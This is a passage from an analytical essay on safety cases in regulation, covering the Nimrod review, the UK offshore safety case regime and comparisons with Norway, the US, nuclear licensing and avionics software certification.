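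Haddon-Cave found that the Ministry had dismantled much of its internal oversight of aircraft. It had abolished full airworthiness audits, the Inspectorate of Flight Safety and the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF. It had also removed a senior tier above the project team's leader, who said in an interview that he felt "abandoned". This supports a broader version of Hopkins's reading, in which the report went unchallenged partly because there was no outside regulator, and partly because the insiders who might have challenged it had lost their posts or weren't doing their jobs.

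### "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the safety case but renaming it "Risk Case", to focus attention on managing risk rather than assuming safety. The new name was meant to change the argument's conclusion. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, had pointed out that no system is absolutely safe. They wanted a safety case to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to indicate where the system still needed work.

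H73, an open fire hazard, is a problem for an engineer who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe, but a proper finding for one who sets out to show which risks are under control and which are not. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry about Goal Structuring Notation, in which the top box usually contains the claim that the system is safe. He warned that logic must "drive the answer", and noted that some of the charts he had seen were yards long.

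A new name can't do much alone, because people may also want to believe that the risks are controlled. The project team could have written a Risk Case that called H73 tolerable. Haddon-Cave presumably knew this, because his other recommendations deal with the document and the arrangements. He wanted each type of aircraft to have one concise Risk Case, backed by a single register of risks, and he wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing it. Risk Cases were to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite" (SHAPED).

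One of the recommendations conflicts with Hopkins's view of regulation. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the Risk Case, and to draw it up and maintain it with the armed services. This would have stopped the outsourcing. But a regulator that owns an argument is badly placed to challenge it, and British safety law usually makes the duty holder the owner partly for that reason. Haddon-Cave also wanted thorough independence in regulation and auditing, and it isn't obvious how a regulator could own the Risk Case and still be independent.

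The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary, told MPs that December about plans for a military aviation authority, changes to airworthiness management and a different relationship with industry. The Military Aviation Authority now regulates military aircraft. It is separate from the project teams, but its powers come from the Defence Secretary, so it is not external in Hopkins's sense.

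The name "safety case" did not change. The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, calls its guidance the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* and keeps the definition of a safety case that the Ministry of Defence used in 2007. The contents page of the Ministry's general procedure also uses the old term. Even Haddon-Cave used it in the title of his 2017 speech.

The Ministry did more to address the problems behind the name. In early 2019, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* announced rules that require a safety case from the concept stage until the end of an aircraft's life. A senior official owns the safety case during development, and designated duty holders, not the regulator, are responsible for the risks of flying. The guidance gives the argument priority over the accumulated evidence and says that operators and maintainers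 must have enough influence over the safety case. It also keeps the Ministry's older distinction between the safety case and the safety case report.

It is less clear how far practice has improved. The regulator commissioned the research behind these rules because its audits had found that people still understood safety cases poorly, especially when buying new aircraft. The researchers reported in October 2016, seven years after the review. In its manual, the regulator says that safety cases were too often just a store of evidence, with nothing to connect it to the claim that the aircraft was safe.

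## The regime: from submission to acceptance to inspection

By law, a company must have an outside body accept its safety case report before it starts running an oil platform off the British coast. The Nimrod's report didn't need acceptance from anyone outside the Ministry of Defence before the aircraft flew. The offshore safety case regime also puts duties on the company before it submits the report and for as long as the platform exists.

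Britain has had three sets of offshore safety case regulations, made in 1992, 2005 and 2015. The first followed Cullen's inquiry, and the third implemented a European Union directive that responded to the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) now cover the territorial sea and the continental shelf beyond it. They define a safety case as a document with specified contents, so in these regulations the term always means the safety case report.

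### Submission and questions

The duty to control risk comes first and doesn't depend on any report. For years the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which contains this general duty, applied only partly to offshore work, alongside separate prescriptive rules. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, considers this mixture untidy at best. An Act of 1992 extended the 1974 Act offshore in full. A company with an accepted report therefore still breaks the law if it ignores a cheap and obvious improvement.

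Suppose a company is planning a new gas platform. As the operator, it is the duty holder, whereas for a mobile drilling rig the duty holder is the owner. The company deals with a "competent authority" made up of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the Secretary of State, acting jointly. The minister's department joined because the 2015 regulations cover major environmental damage as well as danger to people.

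The company first notifies the regulator of its design, early enough that it can still change the design in response to anything the regulator raises within three months. The regulator must reply with comments or confirm that it has none. This step is meant to prevent safety arguments from coming too late to change anything. The company must then submit the safety case report at least six months before the platform starts operating, or at least three months before a drilling rig moves into position. If the six months pass without a decision, the company must keep waiting for one.

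According to Wilkinson, who used to work for HSE, a group of specialists in the platform's technology and management assesses the report to a deadline, usually as a small project, and colleagues review their decision. Thompson and Taylor list 19 templates and guides for these assessors, on subjects from diving to corrosion. If the assessors need more information, the company must supply it and make any necessary changes to the report.

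Wilkinson gives an example of what assessors have to judge. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the living quarters. The company had used quantified risk assessment (QRA), which estimates numerically how likely accidents are and how many people they would kill, to argue that no changes were necessary, although good engineering practice suggested that some were. Moving the pipeline wasn't reasonably practicable, but the platform ended up with stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and a system that automatically releases the pressure in an emergency.

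The public sees the accepted report but not the months of argument before it. Wilkinson thinks people therefore underestimate how much regulators enforce. He may be right, but the same secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check.

### The test for acceptance

The 2015 regulations don't define a good safety argument. They say that the report must contain "sufficient particulars to demonstrate" certain things, including that:

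- the company's management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with the relevant safety law;
- the company has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- the company has assessed those risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

In practice, to "demonstrate" means to give a reasoned explanation, because nobody can prove a platform safe. The explanation only has to cover what the company can reasonably be expected to address when it submits the report. The 1992 regulations expressly required the company to show that it had made risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The 2015 test leaves out those words, but it requires the company to control risks well enough to comply with the relevant law. That law includes the general duty in the 1974 Act, so a report that ignored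 ALARP would still fail.

How a company shows that a risk is ALARP has changed too. According to Hopkins, HSE at first favoured cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on the lives a measure would save, but later relied more on good industry practice. Hopkins approves, pointing out that economists assign lower values to lives in poorer countries, so a pipeline company using their figures could justify spending far less on safety in Nigeria than in Japan.

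The requirement to show compliance with the relevant law makes reports longer. Thompson and Taylor complain that a report about preventing explosions also has to cover room temperatures, rest rooms and washbasins, because other offshore regulations deal with them. They accept that these things matter, but doubt that they belong in a safety case report.

Acceptance means the report passes this test, not that the platform is safe. The regulator may have visited a new platform many times before accepting its report, but it often does much of the checking afterwards. Wilkinson says HSE has seen well-run installations with poor reports, and poor installations whose reports made them look better than they were.

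### Independent verification

The company must also arrange for an independent *verifier* to check the parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, and the parts meant to prevent or limit one. On the gas platform, these would include shutdown valves, fire pumps, gas detectors and the software that connects them. The verifier comments on the company's list of these parts, helps to write the scheme for examining them, studies the designs, carries out tests and reports any problems.

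The company must respond to the verifier's reports and record what it did. It must also record any reservations the verifier expressed about the list or the scheme. All this starts before the company finishes designing the platform and continues until the platform no longer exists. When it submits its safety case report, the company must confirm, after considering the verifier's findings, that its list and maintenance arrangements are suitable.

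The verifier can't examine anything it has been responsible for, and must be sufficiently separate from the managers who are responsible for it. But the company chooses the verifier, and the Nimrod's independent adviser was also a separate organisation. The verifier's task is also narrower than reviewing a safety argument. The verifier can find that a fire pump is in poor condition, but doesn't have to judge whether the company has thought of every way a fire could start.

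Verification replaced an older system under which an offshore installation needed a certificate of fitness. HSE funded a study to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those of keeping the certificates. The researchers had too little cost data and couldn't separate the effects of verification from those of other changes, so they interviewed people in the industry instead.

### Inspection against the accepted report

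Once the regulator has accepted the report, the company must follow the procedures in it that may affect safety or the environment. These procedures are in effect prescriptive rules that the company has written for itself. If the report says that workers test the fire pumps every week, they have to do so even though no regulation mentions weekly tests. Failing to follow them is an offence with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. The company has a defence if following the procedure would have been less safe and it had no time to revise the report.

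Companies have a reason to be vague about what they will do, because "at suitable intervals" is much harder to enforce than "weekly". Wilkinson says HSE's inspectors at first pressed for a lot of detail, partly so that they could take action against a company that didn't do what it had written. This pressure helped make offshore reports as long as they are.

*A Model for Best Practice Safety Regulation in the Mining Industry* (Hopkins and Wilkinson, 2005) describes what a good inspector does on site. The inspector asks to see the emergency water system running, follows one incident report to find out what happened to it, and asks workers whether they know what their training was supposed to teach them. If a warning tag is missing from a piece of equipment, the inspector asks why, rather than just having it replaced. Hopkins and Wilkinson considered whether regulators could save time by checking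 companies' own audits, but concluded that few companies had good enough audit systems, even in mature regimes.

Paterson reports that HSE examined ageing platforms in the 2000s by inspecting about 100 installations, concentrating on how companies maintained their safety-critical equipment. Maintenance quality varied widely, even between installations run by the same company, and companies had trouble tracking which equipment was defective or overdue for work. The main structures and the main equipment containing oil and gas were in reasonable condition, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating.

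None of these platforms could legally operate without an accepted report, so acceptance had not ensured good maintenance. The regime did, however, give HSE a reason to inspect them and the power to act on what it found.

### Revision, refusal and withdrawal

Under the 1992 regulations, every company had to resubmit its safety case every three years and get it accepted again. HSE found that each round achieved less than the one before, and companies increasingly saw the process as bureaucratic. The 2005 regulations replaced resubmission with a thorough review at least every five years, which the 2015 regulations keep. The company sends the regulator a summary of the results within 28 days and doesn't normally need a new acceptance.

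If the company wants to make a material change to the gas platform, such as a major modification, it must usually submit a revised report three months ahead and wait for acceptance. Moving a production platform to a new location always counts as material. Drilling a well never does, but the company has to notify the regulator, usually 21 days beforehand, and can't start if the regulator objects. Other cases are less clear, and the industry's trade body, OEUK, has published *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* to help companies decide. A series of small changes could add up to a large one, as with the cooling pond, without any of them needing acceptance, though the five-yearly review ought to catch this.

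Acceptance lasts for the life of the installation, as Thompson and Taylor write, but the 2015 regulations let the regulator order a full review at any time. It can also order specific revisions if it explains why and gives the company at least 28 days. If the company's revisions are unacceptable, the regulator can suspend the existing report, and the platform must stop operating. Thompson and Taylor understate these powers when they write that, after acceptance, the regulator can only comment on material changes and on failures to follow the report.

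The regulator also has quicker methods. It can notify the company that the measures in the report are insufficient, which makes it unlawful to start or continue operating until the regulator changes its mind. Inspectors can issue prohibition notices under the 1974 Act where there is a risk of serious injury. A company can appeal against a refusal or suspension to the Secretary of State, but the decision stands in the meantime. (Formally, the Secretary of State is also part of the authority that made the decision, though in British law the title can mean any of several ministers.)

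Hopkins and Wilkinson think regulators should rarely need their formal powers, because a company that knows about those powers will usually agree to make changes. That is plausible, but a timid regulator would also refuse very few reports, so a low number of refusals doesn't show that persuasion is working.

### Australian platforms and British reactors

Australia modelled its offshore regime on Britain's. Nuclear regulation in Britain is older and works through a licence.

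| | Who decides | When | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore oil and gas | HSE and the Secretary of State jointly | Before operation, and before a material change takes effect | Whether the report demonstrates adequate control of major accident risks |
| Australian offshore oil and gas | A specialist national regulator, set up in 2005 | As a condition of being allowed to operate | Whether the operator has made its case, including whether it follows "good oil field practice" |
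| British nuclear power | The nuclear regulator, which was part of HSE and is now ONR | Before operation, with conditions that continue afterwards | Whether the operator may hold a licence, one condition of which is to produce and maintain an adequate safety case |

Offshore, the regulator's permission is tied to a particular report, accepted on a particular date. A nuclear licence permits the operator to run the plant and requires it to keep the safety case adequate for as long as the licence lasts. A nuclear operator that let its safety case go out of date could therefore breach its licence even if no regulator had rejected a document. The difference is smaller in practice, because ONR also assesses submissions and gives decisions on ten-yearly reviews, and offshore companies have to keep their reports current.

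The Australian test of good oil field practice shows that a regulator can accept or reject reports and still have firm views about engineering. Hopkins and Wilkinson also describe how the regulator of about 50 major hazard sites in Victoria examined reports in such detail that companies accused it of being prescriptive. Hopkins and Wilkinson suspect that it was only making the companies justify themselves more thoroughly than they had expected.

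### Hopkins's five features

Hopkins argues that a safety case regime works only if companies manage their hazards systematically, they have to justify their choices to a regulator, the regulator is competent and independent, workers take part, and the law imposes a general duty of care. He drew these five conditions mainly from British and Australian offshore law.

A framework for managing hazards requires the company to identify its major hazards, choose controls for them and check that the controls keep working. Without it, managers tend to focus on whatever has caused trouble recently, and a major hazard may cause no trouble for decades. Coal mines in Queensland, Australia, have to plan for each hazard that could kill several people. If water starts seeping from the coal face, which might signal a flood, the plan sets out what to do at each stage, up to evacuating the mine.

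The requirement to make the case means that a company must explain its reasoning to a regulator, including why it chose one control over another, and that the regulator must accept or reject the result. Without this requirement, as in American offshore regulation when Hopkins wrote, an inspector may not discover that a plan is bad until the platform is running.

If the regulator isn't competent, acceptance becomes a formality. A regulator needs staff who can argue with a company's risk managers as equals, so Hopkins says that governments must pay them much more than regulators usually earn. Hopkins and Wilkinson advise against contracting the assessment out to consultants, because the regulator wouldn't develop the expertise to inspect against the safety case later, and there are so few consultants that the ones it hired might have helped to write it. Their main example of failure is the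 British railways, where the government introduced safety cases but tried to minimise the inspectorate's role in approving them. Hopkins and Wilkinson say that this weak regime failed to prevent several catastrophic accidents that followed, though they don't claim that it caused them.

A competent regulator can still lack independence. Before Piper Alpha, the government department that issued licences for oil exploration and production was also responsible for offshore safety. Two members of a committee that reviewed this arrangement dissented, partly because they feared that the regulator and the industry might share values and belong to the same closed groups. Cullen later found that the department's inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

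Involving workers helps a report describe the real platform rather than the one in the drawings, but this has been difficult to achieve through law. The 2005 regulations required each report to summarise how the company had consulted its workers, but Hopkins says unions often complain that such rules don't work well in practice. QRA also makes it harder to involve workers, because it is technical. Companies often hire outside specialists to do it, and few workers can follow the results.

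The general duty of care covers hazards that no specific rule mentions. In the early years of North Sea oil, the government told companies to follow an industry code of practice, which had no legal force. Apparently the only penalty for ignoring it was to take away a company's licence, which would often have been grossly excessive. Thirteen men died when BP's Sea Gem drilling rig sank in December 1965. Under a general duty, a regulator can reject a proposal because a better one is reasonably practicable. It can also prosecute a company whose hazard study missed something that a reasonable operator would have found. After an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Victoria, prosecutors charged the company with failing to identify hazards, assess risks and put controls in place.

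The five features are sensible, but Hopkins supports them with examples rather than by comparing regimes that have all five with regimes that lack one. They also make the theory hard to test. If an accident happens under a safety case regime, a supporter can usually find a feature that was missing or weak. Hopkins and Wilkinson make this argument about the railways, where they arguably see no fault in safety case regimes themselves. To test the theory, someone would have to judge how good each regime was before knowing its accident record.

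### Perceived benefits and prevented accidents

HSE tried to find out early on whether the 1992 regulations were working. Its report, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), brought together five studies, three of them by researchers at Aberdeen University. The university chose the companies itself, so that people would feel able to speak frankly, and interviewed managers at 16 platform operators, five drilling companies and four contractors.

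Managers generally thought the regulations had made people more aware of risks and helped companies spend safety money more sensibly. Workers said they felt more confident. The estimated cost to the industry by the end of 1995 was between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. Managers also complained about paperwork, rigid administration and too much reliance on QRA. Drilling companies said the rules responded to a fire on a large production platform and had little to do with their work.

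The researchers asked companies why they had changed their safety management systems. Nine of the 21 operators and drilling companies credited the regulations at least partly. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was Cullen's report. Some managers thought the shock of Piper Alpha had mattered most, and one called the regulations a "happy coincidence" for changes the company was making anyway. The regulations, the report, the disaster and new rules on emergency valves all came within a few years of each other and affected every company in British waters, so there was no similar group of companies not subject to the regulations to use as a comparison.

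HSE also reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, based on a study of the risk figures in a limited number of safety case reports. Companies had calculated those figures, or hired someone to, while trying to persuade the regulator to accept their reports. The figures might be right, but they are predictions, and a company could lower them without fixing anything by choosing more favourable assumptions.

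Even a company that improved because of the regulations may not have needed the regulator's acceptance to do so. Wilkinson describes an operator that saw the regulations coming, reconsidered where its workers slept, and built a separate support structure for the living quarters, connected to the rest of the complex by a 70-metre bridge. It based the bridge's length on what would happen if one of the pipes that bring oil or gas up from the seabed failed. Because the company made this change before submitting a report, the case is good evidence that the prospect of a regime can change what companies build, but not evidence about the decision to accept a report.

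Managers can reliably report that they held more meetings about risk or moved a wall, but they can't observe an explosion that the regulations prevented. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, concedes that the evidence for safety cases has no rigorous basis, and that it is difficult to prove they prevented something that didn't happen. Hopkins quotes a 2006 study for HSE that found no direct evidence that HSE's onshore rules for major hazards were reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers added that they wouldn't have expected to see such an effect in the statistics because major accidents are so rare.

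Suppose an industry has 100 platforms, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a disaster every year. Its chance of going ten years without a disaster is about 82 per cent. If a new regime halves the risk, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Ten years without a disaster is therefore likely either way, and would be very little evidence that the regime worked. Over 50 years, the industry would expect, on average, one disaster without the regime and half a disaster with it.

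Ordinary injuries are common enough to show a trend, but they mostly have different causes from disasters, so injuries can fall while the risk of disaster rises. Suppose one of those platforms has 20 injuries a year, nearly all from slips, strains and dropped tools, and the company halves the number with better lighting and boots. Over the same period it falls behind on maintaining a shutdown valve, and the valve's chance of failing when needed rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If a gas leak that only this valve can stop happens once in 50 years, the yearly chance of a disaster rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500.

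The number of gas leaks and the amount of overdue maintenance on shutdown valves are better measures because they are closer to the feared accident. HSE has used both. Its inspections to reduce leaks between 2000 and 2004 led it to suspect that platforms were deteriorating and to start its inspections of maintenance. These measures would still not show whether acceptance made a difference, because ageing equipment and oil companies' budgets also affect them.

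## Where one of the three exists without the others

Nobody has run a fair test of regulatory acceptance, which would compare platforms that need it with similar platforms that have everything except that. But some industries and countries have an argument, a report or a regulator's permission without the others, and these cases show what each can do alone. The depot team at its whiteboard had only an argument. The Nimrod had a report but no outside regulator, and AI developers have written safety cases that no regulator had to accept. The table adds five real arrangements.

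| Arrangement | Safety argument | Safety case report | Outside permission before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in airliners | Exists in general form, but unwritten | None; the maker supplies evidence that it met a standard | Yes, for the whole aircraft |
| American process plants and offshore platforms | Partial: an analysis of the hazards | None; the company keeps its own safety documents | Not for the hazard analysis |
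| Norwegian offshore oil and gas | Companies must manage their risks | None that the regulator accepts | Yes, for the activity |
| Large British air traffic providers in 2001 | Yes | Yes, approved by the provider itself | For the provider's safety management system |
| British offshore platforms before Piper Alpha | Left to the people who wrote the rules | None | A certificate of fitness |

### An argument that nobody wrote down

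Aircraft makers usually get approval for their software by following the guidelines in DO-178B, from 1992, or its successor, DO-178C. The guidelines list objectives, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing each one to the code and the tests. DO-178B has 66 objectives for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft and 28 for software whose failure would be minor. The maker shows that it met the objectives, but does not have to explain why meeting them makes the software safe.

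Rushby (2011) argues in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a committee writing such a standard is in effect constructing a generic safety case, a safety argument for a whole class of systems. The members must have discussed why the evidence listed in the standard would be enough, but generally nobody states or records the argument.

Michael Holloway of NASA has reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, and Rushby tried to do the same for the part about reviewing software requirements. The main claim of that part seems to be that the software requirements match those of the larger system. Some of its objectives fit this claim easily, because they check that nothing is missing or wrong and that nothing is there without a reason. Five others don't, including one that the requirements should be verifiable. Rushby suggests that some of the five increase confidence that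 people can do the main checks properly. He may well be right, but he had to infer this because DO-178C doesn't explain it.

DO-178B allows alternative methods that satisfy the intent of an objective, but mostly doesn't state that intent. For the most critical software, for example, engineers must write tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the branches in the code. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but Rushby finds two more. The tests will miss branches unless the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the objective forces engineers to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight. A company could generate its tests from the code instead, test every branch, and lose both of these other benefits without noticing.

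One number in aircraft certification does come with its reasoning. European guidance says that a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. An earlier generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. If an aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each can have a hundredth of that share:

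10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

An engineer whose aircraft has 1,000 such conditions can see that the usual figure is ten times too generous. Nobody can check the software objectives in the same way, because they are all about correctness and DO-178B doesn't explain how more evidence of correctness leads to fewer failures. Researchers have since proposed that more checking raises the probability that the software has no dangerous flaws.

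The unwritten argument has nevertheless served airlines well. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, responding to faulty sensor readings, pushed their noses down. The software seems to have done what its designers specified, so the fault lay in the requirements, and checking code against them wouldn't catch it.

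Rushby thinks the good record is probably due partly to the standard and partly to other conditions. Only a few companies make these systems, and most have long experience. Airliners are all fairly similar and change slowly, and investigators study accidents thoroughly. In the United States, engineers employed by the manufacturers but approved by the regulator follow a project closely from the inside. These conditions may not hold elsewhere. Rushby's example is medical devices, which vary much more. For an unusual device, a general standard may require too little evidence about what makes it dangerous. Without a written argument, people may miss the gap, because they only have to show that the evidence meets the standard.

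### Documents without acceptance

American law requires much of the analysis that would go into a safety case report. Onshore, the process safety management standard requires employers at hazardous plants to identify, evaluate and control the hazards of their processes. Offshore, companies must run a safety and environmental management system. Hopkins wrote in 2012 that American regulators did not evaluate companies' safety plans before letting an operation start.

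For offshore platforms, this is still true. The current federal rules, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (up to date to 14 August 2026), require a company to analyse each facility's hazards, previous incidents, controls and the possible consequences if those controls fail. Before a new facility starts up, the company must confirm that it has acted on the analysis as appropriate. But the company does this pre-startup review itself. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), can ask to see the documents, but the company doesn't need BSEE to accept them.

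A new operator could run a platform for nearly two years before an outsider had to look at its hazard analysis. An accredited audit firm must examine the management system within two years of its introduction and every three years after that. The lead auditor can't be affiliated with the company, but other team members may be its employees. The company sends BSEE the findings and a plan for correcting any deficiencies, and BSEE can object to the plan. BSEE can also inspect at any time, impose penalties, or start proceedings to disqualify the company as an operator.

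Hopkins's point is about hazard plans, and American regulators do approve other things in advance. Under BSEE's *30 CFR Part 250*, for example, companies must apply for permits to drill. Safety and Health Magazine reported a proposal to put into regulation BSEE's existing practice of approving projects that use "new or unusual technology", including equipment for very high pressures. So BSEE can refuse a well or a novel valve. But a company can operate without BSEE accepting an explanation of why the whole platform is safe, so a danger that comes from how separately approved parts work together, like the depot's shared gauge, might get through.

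BSEE meant to leave companies in charge. Hopkins quotes its director at the time, James Watson, who expected the government to do very few audits itself because companies that relied on the government would not be "engaged". The British committee that met after Flixborough objected to licensing on similar grounds. But the American presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon blowout had recommended something close to the North Sea's safety case regime. In BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), the planned revision of the management-system rules would adopt a newer industry standard, cover cybersecurity and change the audits, but the description doesn't mention acceptance.

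Part of the difficulty is that the White House budget office expects evidence, preferably in numbers, that a new regulation's benefits outweigh its costs. Hopkins says this is notoriously hard to show for rules meant to prevent rare events.

Even if acceptance were required, a regulator would need a legal reason to refuse it. In American workplace law, the general duty covers recognised hazards that are "causing or are likely to cause" death or serious harm. Suppose a company decides not to install an automatic cut-out, one of a refinery's four layers of protection against an explosion. The risk might be ten times higher, but an explosion would still be unlikely, so Hopkins thinks a regulator would struggle to use this duty. Under the ALARP duty, the regulator could ask whether fitting the cut-out was reasonably practicable. Hopkins also says the ALARP duty is why drilling rigs in British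 waters have better fire protection than those in the Gulf of Mexico. His source is a widely circulated paper by a former Shell auditor, which is suggestive but not a systematic comparison.

### Permission without an accepted report

In Norway, a company needs consent from Havtil, the offshore safety regulator, to put an offshore facility into use, but this consent isn't acceptance of a safety case report. Havtil's *When do operators require consent?* lists the activities that need consent, including exploration drilling, major modifications and using a facility beyond its design life. Consent means that Havtil is confident the company can carry out the activity prudently and within the regulations. Havtil says consent is not approval of the facility, its equipment or its procedures.

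The regulations, which Havtil describes as performance-based and built on risk management principles, are goal-setting rules. Companies therefore still need to understand their risks.

The Norwegian system differs less from Britain's than it sounds, because either regulator can stop a platform from opening. The British regulator accepts a report, and the company must then follow the safety procedures in it. The Norwegian regulator consents to an activity, and the company must maintain the preconditions for that consent and correct any departure from them on its own initiative. A limit on pressure or crew numbers could bind the company in either country, but in Britain an inspector can look for it in a report that the regulator has already studied.

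Havtil's *Consents* lists permissions it has granted, such as one for Equinor to use a particular drilling rig on the Heidrun field, so it doesn't show how often Havtil refuses. In June 2024, though, the trade magazine *Offshore* reported that Havtil had turned down Shelf Drilling's application for an acknowledgement of compliance, a separate approval for mobile rigs.

A regulator with the power to refuse may still have little influence. In newsinenglish.no's *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (2019), Norway's auditor general says that the regulator, then known as PTIL, "has little impact" on oil companies' safety measures. The criticism is serious, but it is weak evidence for the British model, because the Health and Safety Executive had found that maintenance varied widely on British platforms whose reports it had accepted.

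British air traffic control had a different compromise, which two of its regulators and two Adelard engineers described in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001). Large organisations such as National Air Traffic Services wrote and approved their own safety case reports under management procedures that the regulator had approved, and the regulator audited the results. Smaller organisations typically submitted their reports to the regulator for approval, so the regulator ran something close to a safety case regime for them.

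A large provider may have enough specialists to review a report without involving its authors, which would justify trusting the provider more. But it also has more to lose from delay, and the Nimrod report had passed an internal approval too. The arrangement depends on auditors who read the arguments as well as check that somebody signed them.

For air traffic software, Penny and colleagues wanted the regulator to set limits on what counted as an acceptable argument. They proposed five levels of rigour, depending mainly on how much safety relied on the software. They also thought that a project under stress, with inexperienced contractors and a long contracting chain, deserved closer oversight than a simple repeat of an earlier success. But they couldn't find an acceptable way to put this into the published requirements.

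### Power without a case

Before Piper Alpha, the British government had legal power over offshore platforms but didn't require companies to submit a safety case report. After the Sea Gem sank in 1965, an inquiry recommended replacing the industry's code of practice with binding rules, and in 1971 Parliament passed an Act allowing such rules.

Paterson describes how slowly the rules arrived. Officials made eleven sets of regulations between 1972 and 1980. The first regulations to deal with the substance of health and safety came in 1976, and the regulator later admitted writing them "hurriedly" and without adequate consultation. Rules on well control came last, in 1980, although production had started at the large Forties field in 1975 and at Brent and Piper in 1976.

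Under a safety case regime, a company must explain before production starts how it will control its wells, even if no rule covers wells. An official must then judge the explanation, which still takes expertise but doesn't require anticipating every design.

A regulator could also accept a report that described a platform in detail but never explained why it was safe. Kelly saw many reports with little visible reasoning, so regulators have probably accepted some. A well-documented case is hard to find, and neither the company nor the regulator would have much reason to publicise one. The closest example is airliner software, which the authorities approve without receiving a safety argument. That has mostly worked because a committee had already done the general reasoning, which is not the case for a one-off platform.

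### Which parts depend on the others

The depot team at the whiteboard could find a flaw without a report or a regulator, but people who weren't there would need a written record, as the airliner testing rule shows. A report without an argument can still be useful, since drawings, limits and emergency procedures help the people who run a plant, but they can't use it to work out which of those are safe to change.

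Acceptance depends on both the argument and the document. A regulator can't assess reasoning that stays in the engineers' heads, and if it receives only a description, it can only check the description for accuracy. In Norway, however, an outside body can refuse permission without having the role of accepting safety case reports.

The argument and the report can exist without acceptance. American law, for example, requires companies to analyse hazards and keep records but doesn't make that depend on a regulator's acceptance. Acceptance mainly affects when a flaw is challenged and how much leverage the regulator has to get it fixed. If the depot needed acceptance, an assessor who spotted the shared gauge could delay the opening until the company fitted a float switch. If an auditor found it two years later, the depot would already be taking regular deliveries, and its managers could point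 out that the tank had never overflowed.

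## Which sense critics attack and defenders defend

An offshore company in the United States can start work before any regulator has accepted its argument that the platform is safe. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, many people wanted to change this by copying the North Sea's approach. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, cites examples in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), including a witness before the presidential commission on the disaster, a study group that wrote to the commission, and a conference called "The Great Debate: A Safety Case Regime for U.S. Offshore Drilling and Production?"

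Leveson was an expert consultant to the commission and helped write its report. In the mailing-list thread *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) recalls that many people were suggesting safety cases would solve all the country's troubles. She read everything she could find on them and wrote her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Wilkinson published a critical review of the paper in December 2011 and revised the review in 2014. He had a stake in the question because he had helped develop Britain's offshore regime and was then the principal "architect" of Australia's offshore regulator.

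Leveson's charges and Wilkinson's replies are difficult to compare, because the two of them often use "safety case" for different things.

### The substitution test

One way to tell which sense of "safety case" a claim uses is to replace the term with "safety argument", "safety case report" and "safety case regime" in turn. The evidence usually supports one version better than the others, and some versions make no sense. The table shows this for three claims.

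| Claim | Safety argument | Safety case report | Safety case regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases began after Piper Alpha | False: British nuclear engineers were asking for explicit arguments in the late 1970s | False: chemical manufacturers had to write something similar from 1984 | True offshore, but nuclear licensing is much older |
| Civil aviation does without safety cases | Half true: for software, the reasoning exists but is mostly unwritten | Depends on whether the certification papers count | Half true: a regulator must approve the aircraft, but doesn't accept a safety case report |
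| Safety cases are too long to use | Makes little sense | Plausible, on practitioners' testimony | Makes little sense, though a regime may encourage long reports |

Leveson made the first claim in 2014, adding "I believe". Wilkinson had already objected to a similar sentence in Leveson's paper, pointing out that on the next page Leveson mentions a 1965 nuclear law requiring a safety case.

Leveson also claims that civil aviation does not use safety cases, and she counts this as evidence against them because aviation has one of the best accident records of any industry. Peter Ladkin, who defines a safety case as a rigorous argument set down in documents, thinks that aircraft makers do produce them. Ladkin (2014) considers these safety cases "pretty good in general" but poor for avionics software. Whether aviation's record counts for or against safety cases therefore depends on whose usage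 is right. The two don't appear to disagree about what aircraft makers send to the regulator. Ladkin adds that a good argument against using Britain's offshore regime in the American oil industry would not automatically apply to aircraft certification.

Some claims about safety cases fit none of the three senses, usually because they are about goal-setting rules. An objection that does fit one of the senses should also be tested against the alternative to safety cases. If engineers sometimes copy old safety case reports without thinking, that is a reason to prefer checklists only if engineers fill in checklists more thoughtfully.

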